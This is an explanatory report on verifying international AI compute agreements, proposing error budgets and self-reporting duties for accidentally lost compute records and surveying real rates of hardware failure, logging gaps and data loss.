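# Error budgets and self-reporting duties for accidental loss of AI compute records

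## Why an AI agreement must expect some records to be lost

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the size of its members' training runs or restrict which models they use. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have started to work out how one country could check another's compliance, because an agreement would need credible monitoring to be effective. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rests on this premise and uses export controls on chips as a testing ground for the methods.

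The proposals involve an operator and a verifier. The operator, called the prover in technical papers, runs the data center and keeps its records. The verifier checks the operator's compliance.

Much of the checking would rest on compute records, which are stored records of what AI hardware did. They include logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips, power readings, captured network traffic, and the checkpoints saved of a half-finished model during training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a recent example of using power readings, relies on measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of data centers as already deployable, but visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and a limit on training also covers what the chips do between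 visits.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how records could fill that gap through what they call "compute accounting". The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier checks that the registry is correct. The data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) are too few for a forbidden training run. If a record is lost, for whatever reason, the chip-hours it explained become unexplained.

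### Commitments and challenges

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system of this kind step by step. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya presents it as a draft and asks specialists to point out what is wrong with it, so its gaps are better read as open questions than as decisions.

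The design assumes the worst about both sides. The operator is a government acting together with all its domestic companies, and it wants to break the rules in secret. The verifier is an equally capable state that wants to use the monitoring system to steal the operator's models, code and data. Neither side trusts a chip that the other has made. The design therefore separates collecting evidence from reading it. Collection runs all the time:

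1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It receives everything that crosses: a user's request, the model's answer, file transfers, engineers' remote logins.
2. For each group of packets the tap computes a hash, a short string calculated from the data. The same data always give the same hash, a changed copy gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Once the verifier holds the hash, it serves as a commitment: a fingerprint that fixes what the record was while the record itself stays with the operator.
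3. The hashes leave over an optical fiber that splits in two, so that both parties receive and store the same stream. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sends out nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the plaintext, meaning the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest, an index of which hashes belong to which files.

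The verifier later checks only a random sample of the evidence, by picking some hashes and challenging the operator to produce the matching plaintext. The operator feeds that plaintext into a sealed computing environment inside its own data center, along with the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the chip type, model weights and software versions. Computers that each side trusts then check the plaintext against the hashes, rerun the work, screen it for forbidden uses and compare results. If they find no problem, little more than the list of challenged hashes leaves the environment.

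The arrangement lets the verifier check a record without ever holding it, so only the operator has the record. If the operator loses it, the verifier still knows that some traffic existed and when its hash arrived, but cannot learn anything about the traffic's contents from the hash.

### How much there is to lose

The operator has to maintain a very large data store. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimated how much storage a closely related tap would need. They assumed 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and sending out about 200 bytes per token. That comes to roughly 1,260 petabytes a year, which they priced at about €22.5 million on 28-terabyte hard drives.

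Those figures imply 45,000 drives, and the price covers only one copy of the data. Cankaya and colleagues call the estimate a pessimistic upper bound and expect that better packaging and compression could cut it by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold cut would still leave 450 drives for each year of records, and hard drives fail even when their operators are honest.

How long the operator must keep the store running is unsettled. Cankaya has the operator hold the plaintext "for as long as needed" and sets no period. The only retention figure in the working paper is 72 hours, in a footnote on a US government logging rule that the White House budget office rescinded in May 2026. The design favors much longer storage, because the verifier may challenge old records at any later date and examine them with newer software. This helps against cheating, because a cheat would have to guess what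 future software will miss. But for as long as challenges are allowed, an honest operator also risks losing records by accident.

If the operator can regenerate the exact stream of packets, it does not need to have stored every byte. Cankaya points to unpublished work in which a specially built network stack does this. The operator would still have to preserve whatever the regeneration starts from.

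Hashes also make small losses bigger. A file with one damaged byte may still be readable, but its hash will no longer match. In an example meant to explain indexing, Cankaya and colleagues suppose that each hash covers 150 network frames, each frame carries one token, and two answers run to 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. An operator that loses the second answer can no longer match the first hash, even though its record of the first answer is intact. Covering more frames with each hash leaves fewer hashes to store but increases the damage from each accident. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, the extreme case they mention, one lost frame would leave the operator unable to match the hash for the whole month.

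### When a challenged record is missing

In Cankaya's design, three things can stop a check early. If the rerun does not reproduce the recorded output, the two sides investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the trusted computers disagree, no result leaves the environment and the two sides again investigate. But if the challenged plaintext is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the challenge outright.

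That last rule fits poorly with an earlier part of the same paper, on what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A technical mismatch does not show its own cause. For example, a hash could fail to verify because of attempted evasion, a memory bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a misjudgment by the evaluation software. The paper therefore treats the same event as ambiguous in one passage and as an outright failure in the other. The two passages would be consistent if failing a challenge were the first step of an inquiry and not necessarily a violation of the agreement. But the list of stopping conditions mentions investigation for the other two cases and not for this one.

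Cankaya warns that false alarms will quickly bring down the agreement if a verifier treats every fault as a deliberate violation. The mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction is the cautionary example. Random sampling increases this risk, because a sample large enough to expose a cheat who falsified one record in a thousand is just as likely to find a gap at an honest operator that lost one in a thousand.

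Excusing every fault is no better. The design relies on deterring what Aumann and Lindell, in work on cryptographic security, call a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such an adversary holds back when

*probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.*

A plausible excuse reduces the expected penalty for cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that the detection probability is 0.5, the penalty is 10 and the gain is 2. The expected penalty is then 5, which is more than the gain, so cheating is not worthwhile. If the verifier accepts an innocent explanation in 70 percent of the cases it detects, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5, which is less than the gain, so cheating becomes worthwhile. This happens even though the taps and hashes work equally well in both cases, because the verifier now accepts excuses such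 as a broken disk.

Cankaya writes that a solution would need tests before deployment to identify the typical false alarms and their sources. The two sides would also need to agree on a procedure of escalating disclosure and investigation that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The working paper does not supply this procedure. What "investigation" means is partly a political question, which Cankaya treats as out of scope, and he asks readers how to solve the attribution problem to both parties' satisfaction.

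The taps raise a similar problem. Cankaya expects the verifier to notice if commitments stop arriving, and lists this as one of the obstacles to an operator disabling the monitoring. But a power cut at the tap would also stop the commitments. The paper leaves open how to power the taps, and it has no rule for the hours when an honest operator's tap was down.

In the working paper, Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a "budgeted rate" of faults, above which suspicion arises, but this budget covers faults that could leak information to the verifier, not records that the operator has lost. The sealed environment releases a result only when the computers inside it agree, so a verifier's computer could deliberately give a wrong answer to block the release. The absence of a result would then give the verifier one bit, a single yes or no, about the operator's secret data. The budget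 protects the operator by limiting how often this may happen.

### Missing records in other proposals

Cankaya and colleagues come closest to planning for innocent failure. Using figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, they estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. They worry that an operator could fake such failures to smuggle out information, by choosing the exact point at which an answer breaks off. At the normal failure rate, the operator could leak only about a kilobit a day this way, and they suggest screening the traffic for suspicious failure rates. Expecting a certain number of accidents and looking more closely when there are more would suit lost records very well, but they apply this approach only to answers that break off while the system is running. For stored data, they say the operator must keep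 all the data that was hashed for as long as the agreement requires, or as long as the operator wants to be able to demonstrate compliance. They do not discuss what happens if the operator tries to keep the data and fails.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, discuss missing records chiefly as a form of concealment. In one of their schemes, chips issue signed certificates of the work they have done, and the operator might delete or hide some. The proposed defenses include keeping a secure count on each chip of the certificates it has issued, and comparing the certificates with the operator's total computing. Either would show that a certificate was missing, but not whether it had been hidden or lost by accident.

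In Baker and colleagues' version of compute accounting, the verifier would ideally account for all of the operator's computing, but they ask only for a fraction high enough to rule out large undeclared uses. An allowance for lost records could fit inside that margin, though they do not say how large the margin is. They are concerned with a different kind of honest shortfall, in which an operator cannot explain all the computing the verifier has estimated because its chips ran less efficiently than the verifier assumed.

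They suggest storing data for a short time, perhaps days, or storing only a small random sample. They propose this for confidentiality, but either step would also leave the operator with less to lose. Keeping data for only days would, however, rule out most of the later re-examination that Cankaya wants. They discuss hardware errors briefly, noting that memory errors are very rare and can be fixed by rerunning the computation, but rerunning does not help if the input is missing.

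Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings in general, starting with a request for clarification. They also note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An operator that has really lost a record could then be presumed in violation, because from outside it may look just like one that refuses to hand the record over.

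Neither Cankaya's working paper nor the fingerprinting paper specifies how many records an honest operator may lose, or what it must do when it discovers a loss. Baker and colleagues' appendices on certificates, compute accounting, storage and ambiguous findings contain no such rule either. This is probably because the field is young, more than because anyone has decided against such rules, since many of the monitoring devices do not exist yet and their designers have focused on whether they can work at all.

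### Error budgets and self-reports

Two provisions could fill the gap. Neither comes from the AI proposals above, but other fields have similar ones. For example, states must send the International Atomic Energy Agency a special report when they may have lost nuclear material.

An error budget is the amount of record loss that an agreement allows over a stated period before any consequence follows. The parties would set it in advance, based on measurements of how often honest operators lose records, so that a single missing file would not count as a violation but operators could not excuse unlimited losses.

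A self-report is an operator's notice that it has lost a record, sent before the verifier asks for that record. A duty to self-report would require the operator to send this notice promptly. It would also distinguish a self-reported loss from a discovered gap, which is an unreported missing record that the verifier finds.

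## Defining a lost record and detecting that it is missing

The parties must agree on what a lost record is before they can write an error budget or a duty to self-report. A workable definition is a record that the agreement requires but the operator can no longer produce in usable form, whatever the cause.

There is precedent for defining loss without regard to its cause. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, studies customers who store data with a company they do not trust and later challenge it to prove that it still has the data. If the company cannot answer, the data counts as lost, whether the disks failed, an insider attacked them, or the company deleted rarely used files to resell the space. Customers cannot tell these causes apart from outside, and a company worried about its reputation may try to hide even an accident. If the definition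 depended on the cause, the operator and the verifier would have to settle the cause before they could count a record as lost.

### Five reasons a record may be missing

The clearest case is a record that the operator captured but that was later destroyed, for instance by a fire or a faulty script. It counts as lost unless another copy survives or the operator can regenerate it exactly.

A corrupted record, which is still on the disk but no longer matches its commitment, should also count as lost, because the verifier cannot tell accidental damage from deliberate alteration. The operator should have a chance to repair it first, though. If a hash covers 150 network frames of 200 bytes each (240,000 bits) and one bit has flipped, the operator can try flipping each bit in turn until the hash matches. This takes an ordinary computer about a minute, and a match shows that the repair is correct.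 Damage to part of a log need not make the whole log count as lost. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents a system in which an auditor can still identify all the unaltered entries before the point of change, so only the later ones would count as lost.

Moving data to a new storage system can leave a record intact but unreadable, perhaps because the decryption key stayed behind or no current program opens the old format. This should count as a loss, and US tax rules on electronic records likewise cover records that a taxpayer can no longer process. A matching hash doesn't rule out this kind of loss, because it shows only that the data is unchanged. A record is usable only if the verifier can carry out its check, which in Cankaya's design includes repeating the computation exactly. That requires the chip type, the model weights, the software versions, the way the work was split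 across chips, and the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips handled together at each step. The batch size keeps changing while the system runs, so the operator must log it or preserve whole batches. Many records depend on the same file of model weights, so an operator that loses the weights of a retired model can no longer support a rerun of any answer the model gave, even if it has kept all the traffic.

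A record should also count as lost if the agreement required it but nobody captured it while the chips ran, because those chip-hours are as unexplained as they would be if the record had been destroyed. These cases should preferably go in a separate tally with a smaller allowance, because no commitment exists to show what the record would have contained. If the chips were switched off, no record was due. If the verifier's own tap failed, the missing record should not count against the operator's error budget, because a hostile verifier could otherwise use up that budget by sabotaging its own equipment.

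*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a stricter rule that could apply to tap outages. It requires AI hardware to be powered off when verification methods cannot give enough assurance about how the hardware is being used. This would leave few uncaptured hours to count, but expensive chips would sit idle whenever a tap broke.

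The remaining case is permitted rotation, which is deletion on a schedule agreed in advance. It is not a loss, because the agreement no longer requires the record.

### Rotation schedules and deletion holds

Storage costs are a weak reason to delete records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add around 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing the data with a large model. Confidentiality, the reason they give for keeping data only briefly, is a better one because the data could include medical records or classified intelligence. Their appendix on storage has no rules for deleting records, so the rules below are only an illustration.

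If the parties agree on 90 days, both can start counting when a hash arrives. Cankaya's taps send no timestamps, because the last digits could carry hidden information, so each party notes the arrival time itself. Their clocks should differ only slightly.

The schedule should also leave the operator no choice about which records to delete. If it allowed deletion after 90 days but did not require it, an operator could keep harmless records to show the verifier and delete the damaging ones. The verifier might want to preserve a sample for longer, and Baker and colleagues suggest that it choose the sample from the list of hashes without seeing the data. They also consider having the operator keep only data whose hash falls in a certain range, but an operator could make tiny changes to its data until it got the hash it wanted.

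A challenge should trigger a deletion hold. The operator would suspend rotation for the challenged record and for everything needed to check it, including the model weights, the manifest entries and any other traffic under the same hash. The hold would last until the parties closed the challenge, so that the operator could not stall until the deletion date.

Holds also need limits. A verifier that wanted to steal the operator's data could place every record on hold forever and turn a 90-day store into a permanent one. The parties could cap the share of records on hold at any time, or let a hold lapse after a month unless the verifier gives a reason to renew it. They would also need a few days between the deadline for challenges and deletion. If the verifier may challenge a record until day 90 and the operator doesn't delete it until day 95, the parties will argue less about whether the challenge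 or the deletion came first.

Records that rotation deletes early count as lost. If someone mistakenly sets the deletion script to 60 days instead of 90, its first run deletes 30 days of records that the verifier could still have challenged. For 100,000 chips running around the clock, those records cover 72 million chip-hours. The loss should still count after the 90 days have passed, because otherwise an operator could delete awkward records early and hope that no challenge came before the scheduled date. Deleting a record on hold should also count as a loss, even if the script deleted it on the usual date.

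### Knowing how many records there should be

Nobody can notice that a record is missing without knowing that it should exist. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) design a protocol for spot-checking private data. They note that a random sample of committed items is evidence about the quality of those items but cannot show that the owner left nothing out. They add that election audits leave that question to a separate compliance audit.

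Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect a missing record. If a tap numbers its hashes and the verifier receives 1,041 followed by 1,043, then 1,042 is missing. But if the log stops at 1,043, the verifier cannot tell from the numbering whether there was ever a 1,044. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) uses a hash tree to deal with missing entries. The tree combines the hashes of all entries step by step into a single root hash. A verifier that has kept an earlier root and knows how many entries it covered can detect that the log has since become shorter.

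Heartbeat messages help detect when the most recent entries are missing. These are short signals that a device sends at fixed intervals, even if it has nothing to report. Without them, an idle data center, which produces little traffic, could be hard to distinguish from one with a broken tap. The interval between messages also matters. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging scheme in which smart devices submit their log hashes in batches. An attacker could cut off the unsent entries before a batch goes out and pretend they never existed, so the scheme adds a safeguard against this to each submission.

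In a hash chain, each entry includes the previous entry's hash, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. This gives little protection if the operator holds the only copy. As *Traceable World State* (2026) explains for robot logs, an attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside checkpoint can calculate a new, unbroken chain. Someone other than the operator has to keep at least a recent hash. *Fides* (2020), a system for managing data on untrusted servers, keeps the full log on every server, so an auditor can detect a log with its last entries missing as long as one server is honest.

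In Cankaya's design, the operator can check for lost records by comparing its own store with the verifier's collection of commitments. The weak point is the link between the tap and the verifier, where the operator might drop commitments. Cankaya asks readers whether the taps should sign the roots of a growing hash tree, so that the verifier could tell from a later root that an earlier hash had never arrived.

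The manifest is less reliable because the operator writes it, but the verifier can still look for hashes that no listed file accounts for. The operator could also lose the manifest itself, and the verifier would then have to challenge long stretches of traffic and hope they contain complete files.

Detecting work that no tap or log recorded requires comparing totals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer show that the computation in all its verified workloads adds up to the full capacity of its data centers. Business documents could provide another total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics to work out how much computing a cloud provider supplied to each customer. If the provider billed someone for 10,000 chip-hours and its compute records cover only 9,000, then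 1,000 chip-hours lack a record. This comparison should work well for honest mistakes, but it is weaker against Cankaya's worst-case operator, which could have its companies falsify the bills too.

### Losing the plaintext and losing the capture

If the operator loses the plaintext but the verifier still has the commitment, both can locate the gap exactly because they know which tap the hash came from, when it arrived and roughly how much traffic it covered.

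If the operator still has the inputs, model weights and settings, it may be able to recover the lost record by rerunning the work and generating the traffic again. A matching hash then shows that the new copy is identical to the lost one, so the verifier need not trust the operator's account of what happened. This depends on the still unpublished network stack that reproduces every packet exactly.

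Inputs are harder to replace than outputs because users' prompts come from outside the data center, so it makes sense for an operator to keep more copies of inputs. Baker and colleagues suggest that some customers could store their own data and submit them when asked. They propose this to protect confidentiality, but a customer's copy could also replace one the operator had lost.

When the capture itself is lost, there is no hash to compare with a reconstruction. The operator can offer job logs or rerun what it claims to have run, but it could have invented that account afterwards. The verifier knows only how long the tap was not recording and how many chips it covered. If a tap on a group of 500 chips fails for six hours, the verifier has to allow for up to 3,000 chip-hours of forbidden work, unless separate evidence such as power readings supports a lower figure.

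### Weighting losses by chip-hours

The parties also need a unit for the error budget. Files and bytes are easy to count, but neither reflects how much computing a loss leaves unexplained. Compare two accidents:

- An operator loses a 2-megabyte scheduler log that was the only record of 10,000 chips for 30 days. The log covered 7.2 million chip-hours.
- Another operator loses two hours of traffic from a group of 500 chips. At the rates in the earlier storage estimate, this comes to 1.44 terabytes, but it covered only 1,000 chip-hours.

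The second loss is 720,000 times larger in bytes but 7,200 times smaller in chip-hours. Counting files would be no better, since an operator could split its logs into millions of files and make any single loss look trivial.

Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting already requires the operator to make its final argument in chip-hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, similarly defines a threshold as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. If the parties also measure losses in chip-hours, they can see how much of the margin an accident has used up. They would need a conversion factor for different chips, because a new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one.

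A loss should be measured by the number of chip-hours that no surviving record accounts for. If a scheduler log disappears but the surviving traffic records are enough to verify the work, the loss is minor. If the weights of a retired model disappear, the measure should include all the chip-hours whose records can no longer be checked.

This unit works best for limits on large training runs. Cankaya also wants to detect forbidden uses of permitted models, and some of those uses might take very little computing. A few missing chip-hours could then matter a great deal, so an agreement that bans particular uses would probably also need a limit on the number of missing records.

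### What random challenges find

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is missing and the verifier challenges *n* at random. Each challenge has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a record that is still there. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If 1 percent of the records are missing, 300 challenges find at least one gap with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the probability falls to about 26 percent. Cankaya gives figures for other sample sizes:

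| Random challenges | Chance of finding a gap if 1% are missing | Chance if 0.1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 challenges work about as well for a billion records as for a million. Nor does it matter whether the missing records are scattered or were all lost in one fire. The chance of detection is slightly higher in a small store because the verifier never draws the same record twice. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) tested this on 1,000 stored objects, ten of which had been altered. Samples of 300 found at least one altered object 97 percent of the time. If only one object is altered, a sample of that size has a 30 percent chance of including it.

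A single audit can therefore easily miss a small loss, but repeated audits are more likely to find it. If 0.1 percent of the records stay missing and the verifier makes 300 fresh challenges every month, it has about a 97 percent chance of finding a gap within a year. If the records remain open to challenge for that long, an operator deciding whether to report a small loss has to consider the later audits.

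The verifier also has to sample the right unit. If the lost scheduler log were one file among a million, 300 random file challenges would have about a 0.03 percent chance of hitting it. The verifier could instead pick a random chip and a random hour and ask for the records that cover them. In a fleet of 100,000 chips over 90 days, the lost log would cover 3.3 percent of the chip-hours, and 300 such challenges would be almost certain to find the gap.

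None of this works if the operator can get a new draw when it dislikes the first. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items, ten of them bad, when each sample contains a tenth of the items. The owner escapes detection 35 percent of the time with one draw, but 88 percent of the time if it can secretly make five and show only the best. An operator that could blame a technical fault and ask for another draw would gain a similar advantage. Karamuk and colleagues' protocol does not allow such retries, so a real server failure also fails the audit. For lost records, a softer rule might be enough, in which the verifier may pick a replacement but the missing record still counts as a loss.

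Operators can also store their data so that small accidents do not cause losses. Ateniese and Burns's group recommend adding check blocks, which the operator can use to reconstruct missing data. In one of their examples, the operator adds eight check blocks to every 100 blocks of data and can recover the data if no more than eight of the 108 are missing. Scattered disk errors affecting 0.1 percent of the blocks would almost never exceed that limit, but a fire that destroyed the data and the check blocks together could.

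## Measuring how often records are lost by accident

To set an error budget, the parties need to know how many records an honest operator loses in an ordinary year. Most published statistics cover broken equipment. When a disk breaks, no records are lost if another copy survives. A data center can also lose a week of logs while all its disks are working, because the program that collects the logs has stopped.

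### Hardware failures

The cloud storage company Backblaze (2026) publishes failure statistics for its own hard drives. From January to March 2026, 1,030 of the 341,263 drives in its sample failed, equivalent to 1.24 percent a year. Backblaze reported 1.36 percent for 2025 as a whole. At the 2026 rate, about 560 of the 45,000 drives in the earlier storage estimate would fail each year, and five or six would fail in a store a hundred times smaller.

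Few of these drive failures caused data loss, because Backblaze's software largely prevents it. Failure rates also vary between drive models, from zero to 4.9 percent in the same quarter, so an operator that used only one bad model could have four times the average failure rate. Backblaze was investigating a model with two separate mechanical faults. One of them affected drives as they powered off and on again, so a power cut could break many of these drives on the same day.

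The rate also depends on the counting rule. Backblaze's program logs a failure when a drive present one day is missing the next. In the third quarter of 2025, Backblaze temporarily removed some drives for an upgrade, and the program counted them as failures. The program also misses drives that fail on their first day, and the company thinks it has probably under-reported these.

AI clusters fail far more often than disks do, but their operators usually count interrupted jobs rather than lost records. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring training job at Meta that ran on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Hardware caused 78 percent of the 678 interruptions, most often through faults in the chips' memory, while solid-state drives caused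 30. They expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of a lower rate, one failure every 30 minutes, which matches the Llama 3 figure of one per 50,000 chip-hours.

An interruption may destroy no records at all, and the amount lost depends mainly on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Meta's debugging tool, for example, holds trace data temporarily in each server's memory and fetches it every 5 to 20 seconds, so a crash could erase whatever the tool has not yet fetched. At Meta's rate of 0.84 interruptions per server a year, an operator would lose about 0.00005 percent of its records if each interruption erased 20 seconds of them. If each one instead stopped the server's logging for a day before anyone noticed, the loss would be 0.23 percent, more than 4,000 times as much.

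A log that has stopped receiving entries is easy to overlook. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes monitoring software that keeps reporting on a server's working GPUs after another GPU has dropped out. The remaining readings look normal, and staff can easily mistake the missing ones for noise. At Meta, a firmware bug made some solid-state drives read-only, so they could not store new log entries, but automated checks found and removed the affected servers.

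Other hardware figures are harder to convert into a loss rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* warns against counting every server that staff take out of service as a failure, because staff remove some for poor performance or as a precaution. Manufacturers' specifications are no substitute because real failure rates are substantially higher, according to research reviewed in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026).

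### Gaps in log collection

In *Anonymization of System Logs for Privacy and Storage Benefits*, Ghiasvand and Ciorba (2017) directly measured missing records on Taurus, a supercomputer at the Technical University of Dresden with 2,014 computing nodes (individual machines). Each node should have produced one log file a day, for a total of about 793,000 files over the thirteen months from February 2016 to February 2017. Of these, 3 percent were missing.

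Most of the missing files came from three incidents: scheduled maintenance, an automatic response to overheating, and a failure of the central machine that collected the logs. The 3 percent figure may be too high for an error budget, because a node that is switched off for maintenance has no records to produce. But it may also be too low, because Ghiasvand and Ciorba counted a day as complete if its file existed, even if some entries were missing.

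Taurus does not seem unusual. *Anomaly Detection in High Performance Computers* (2019) attributes gaps in its data mainly to interruptions in collection and notes that similar studies often have the same problem.

Equipment outside data centers can lose a far larger share of its records. *The Tethys Dataset* (2026) covers seven years of hourly readings from 45 smart water meters, and 1,109,219 of the 2,525,344 expected readings are missing. Even the best meter has 83.3 percent of its readings. Water meters are a poor guide to the loss rate in a data center, but they show how much can go missing when nobody makes sure every reading arrives.

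| Source | Sample and period | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | 341,263 hard drives, January–March 2026 | 1.24% a year | Failed hardware |
| Backblaze | 344,196 hard drives, 2025 | 1.36% a year | Failed hardware |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Training job on about 32,000 GPUs, period not stated | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | Interrupted training, mostly from hardware faults |
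| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | IBM's AI clusters, period not stated | 2–5% a month | Failed hardware |
| Ghiasvand and Ciorba | 2,014 supercomputer nodes, February 2016–February 2017 | 3% of daily log files | Missing records |
| *The Tethys Dataset* | 45 water meters, seven years | 43.9% of hourly readings | Missing records |

### Migrations and software changes

In September 2024 Microsoft permanently lost some of the security logs that its cloud customers use to spot intrusions. *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* (Help Net Security, 2024) quotes the company's own review of the incident. A fix to Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in the monitoring agents, the programs that upload log data. The problem began late on September 2, and Microsoft detected it on September 5. Two weeks later its engineers began repeatedly restarting the agents as a workaround, but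 this was only partly effective.

Microsoft fixed the problem by undoing a change to the service, a company vice president told Cybersecurity Dive. According to a customer notice that Business Insider obtained, the gap ended on September 19, but the security company Mitiga gives the date as October 3. Microsoft called the data "partially incomplete", which is too vague to give a loss rate. The gap affected several kinds of log at once, including sign-in records and security alerts, so customers could not always use one log to fill in what was missing from another.

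A smaller incident took longer to discover. Graphisoft (2025), a software company, posted what appears to be a notice from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Engineers had updated one cluster of machines in western Europe to a version that was incompatible with the others in the region, so the system sent customers' performance measurements to the wrong places. This went on for more than four days until a customer reported it. The engineers then fixed it in about eight hours.

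A log can also have gaps from the start. While researching a phishing technique, Datadog Security Labs noticed that some changes to AI agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio were missing from the activity logs, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Finding this kind of gap required someone to make a change and then look for its entry, because no alarm would go off for entries the logging system was not set up to check for.

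None of these cases involved moving a store to new equipment. Counts of failed disks or missing files would not include records that such a move left unreadable.

### Mistaken deletion

Kyoto University lost supercomputer data in December 2021 because of a script meant to delete old log files. According to The Stack, an update by the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, caused the script to delete almost every file older than ten days in a large storage area. The supplier accepted full responsibility.

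The university reported in *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) that the script ran for about 43 hours, from the afternoon of December 14 until midday on December 16, and deleted roughly 34 million files totaling 77 terabytes. The university announced the loss and emailed the affected users on the day the deletion stopped. Fourteen research groups lost files, and four of them had no backup to restore from.

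A script with the same fault would do much more damage to a store of compute records. If the operator keeps records for 90 days and the script deletes everything older than ten days, one run removes almost nine-tenths of the store.

### Why averages mislead

Taurus lost few or no log files on most days and many during a handful of incidents, so the average of 3 percent describes neither situation. Faults were also concentrated at Meta, where Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers.

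Data centers with the same average loss can also face very different risks. Suppose that each of 100 data centers loses 1 percent of its records every year, or that each has a 1 percent chance every year of losing everything. The average loss is 1 percent in both cases, but in the second case a data center has a 90 percent chance of losing no records in ten years. Judging by those ten years, it would seem to need no allowance, yet losing everything would exceed any reasonable allowance.

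It also matters whether losses happen at the same time. *The Tethys Dataset* tests whether gaps on different meters overlap in calendar time, since gaps of the same length on different dates are not a shared event. When gaps overlap, an analyst cannot estimate a missing reading from neighboring meters, because those readings are missing too. Similarly, a verifier could use power readings to check a period with no traffic records, but not if the same outage stopped both from being recorded.

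The parties should therefore collect the number of incidents, the date of each, and the chip-hours lost in each, not just a yearly percentage. They can then set separate limits on the number and size of incidents they will tolerate.

### Common-cause losses and extra copies

Keeping a second copy is the usual protection against loss, but it fails if one event destroys both copies, as a fire did at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025.

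According to *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (The Korea Times, 2026), state auditors found that two unlicensed firms were replacing batteries without having switched off the power to the battery rack. They also found that an official had turned away fire inspectors five months earlier because the server rooms were a security zone.

Four days after the data centre fire in South Korea, *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea* (Sakshi Post) reported that 96 computer systems had been destroyed and 647 services affected. Two weeks after the fire, the government raised the number of affected services to 709, according to *36.7 per cent of online govt services restored after data centre fire* (Sakshi Post). Full restoration took 95 days.

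Most of these services were only interrupted, so the number of services is a poor measure of how much data was lost. G-Drive, the government's shared cloud storage, did lose data. The servers and the backup equipment were in the same space, and copying to a remote site had not worked properly, according to *3000억 DR 시장 열린다* (ZDNet Korea, 2026), a Korean-language report on disaster recovery. A year after the fire, the government was still building the replacement. It plans to have 121 of the Daejeon systems copied in real time to another center by mid-2027, according to *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026).

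Even a temporary outage this long would be a problem under an AI agreement. If the operator may delete records after 90 days and the system takes 95 days to restore, every record in the store would pass its deletion date before the system came back. Unless the parties extended the retention period during an outage, the verifier would never get to challenge those records.

A simple calculation shows how much common causes matter. Suppose that each copy of a record has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a year, and that 5 percent of those losses come from events that destroy every copy. Each copy then has a 0.95 percent chance of an independent loss, and there is a 0.05 percent chance of losing all the copies together. The probability of losing both of two copies is approximately

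*0.0095² + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.*

With three copies, the first term becomes 0.0095³, which is negligible, but the second term stays the same.

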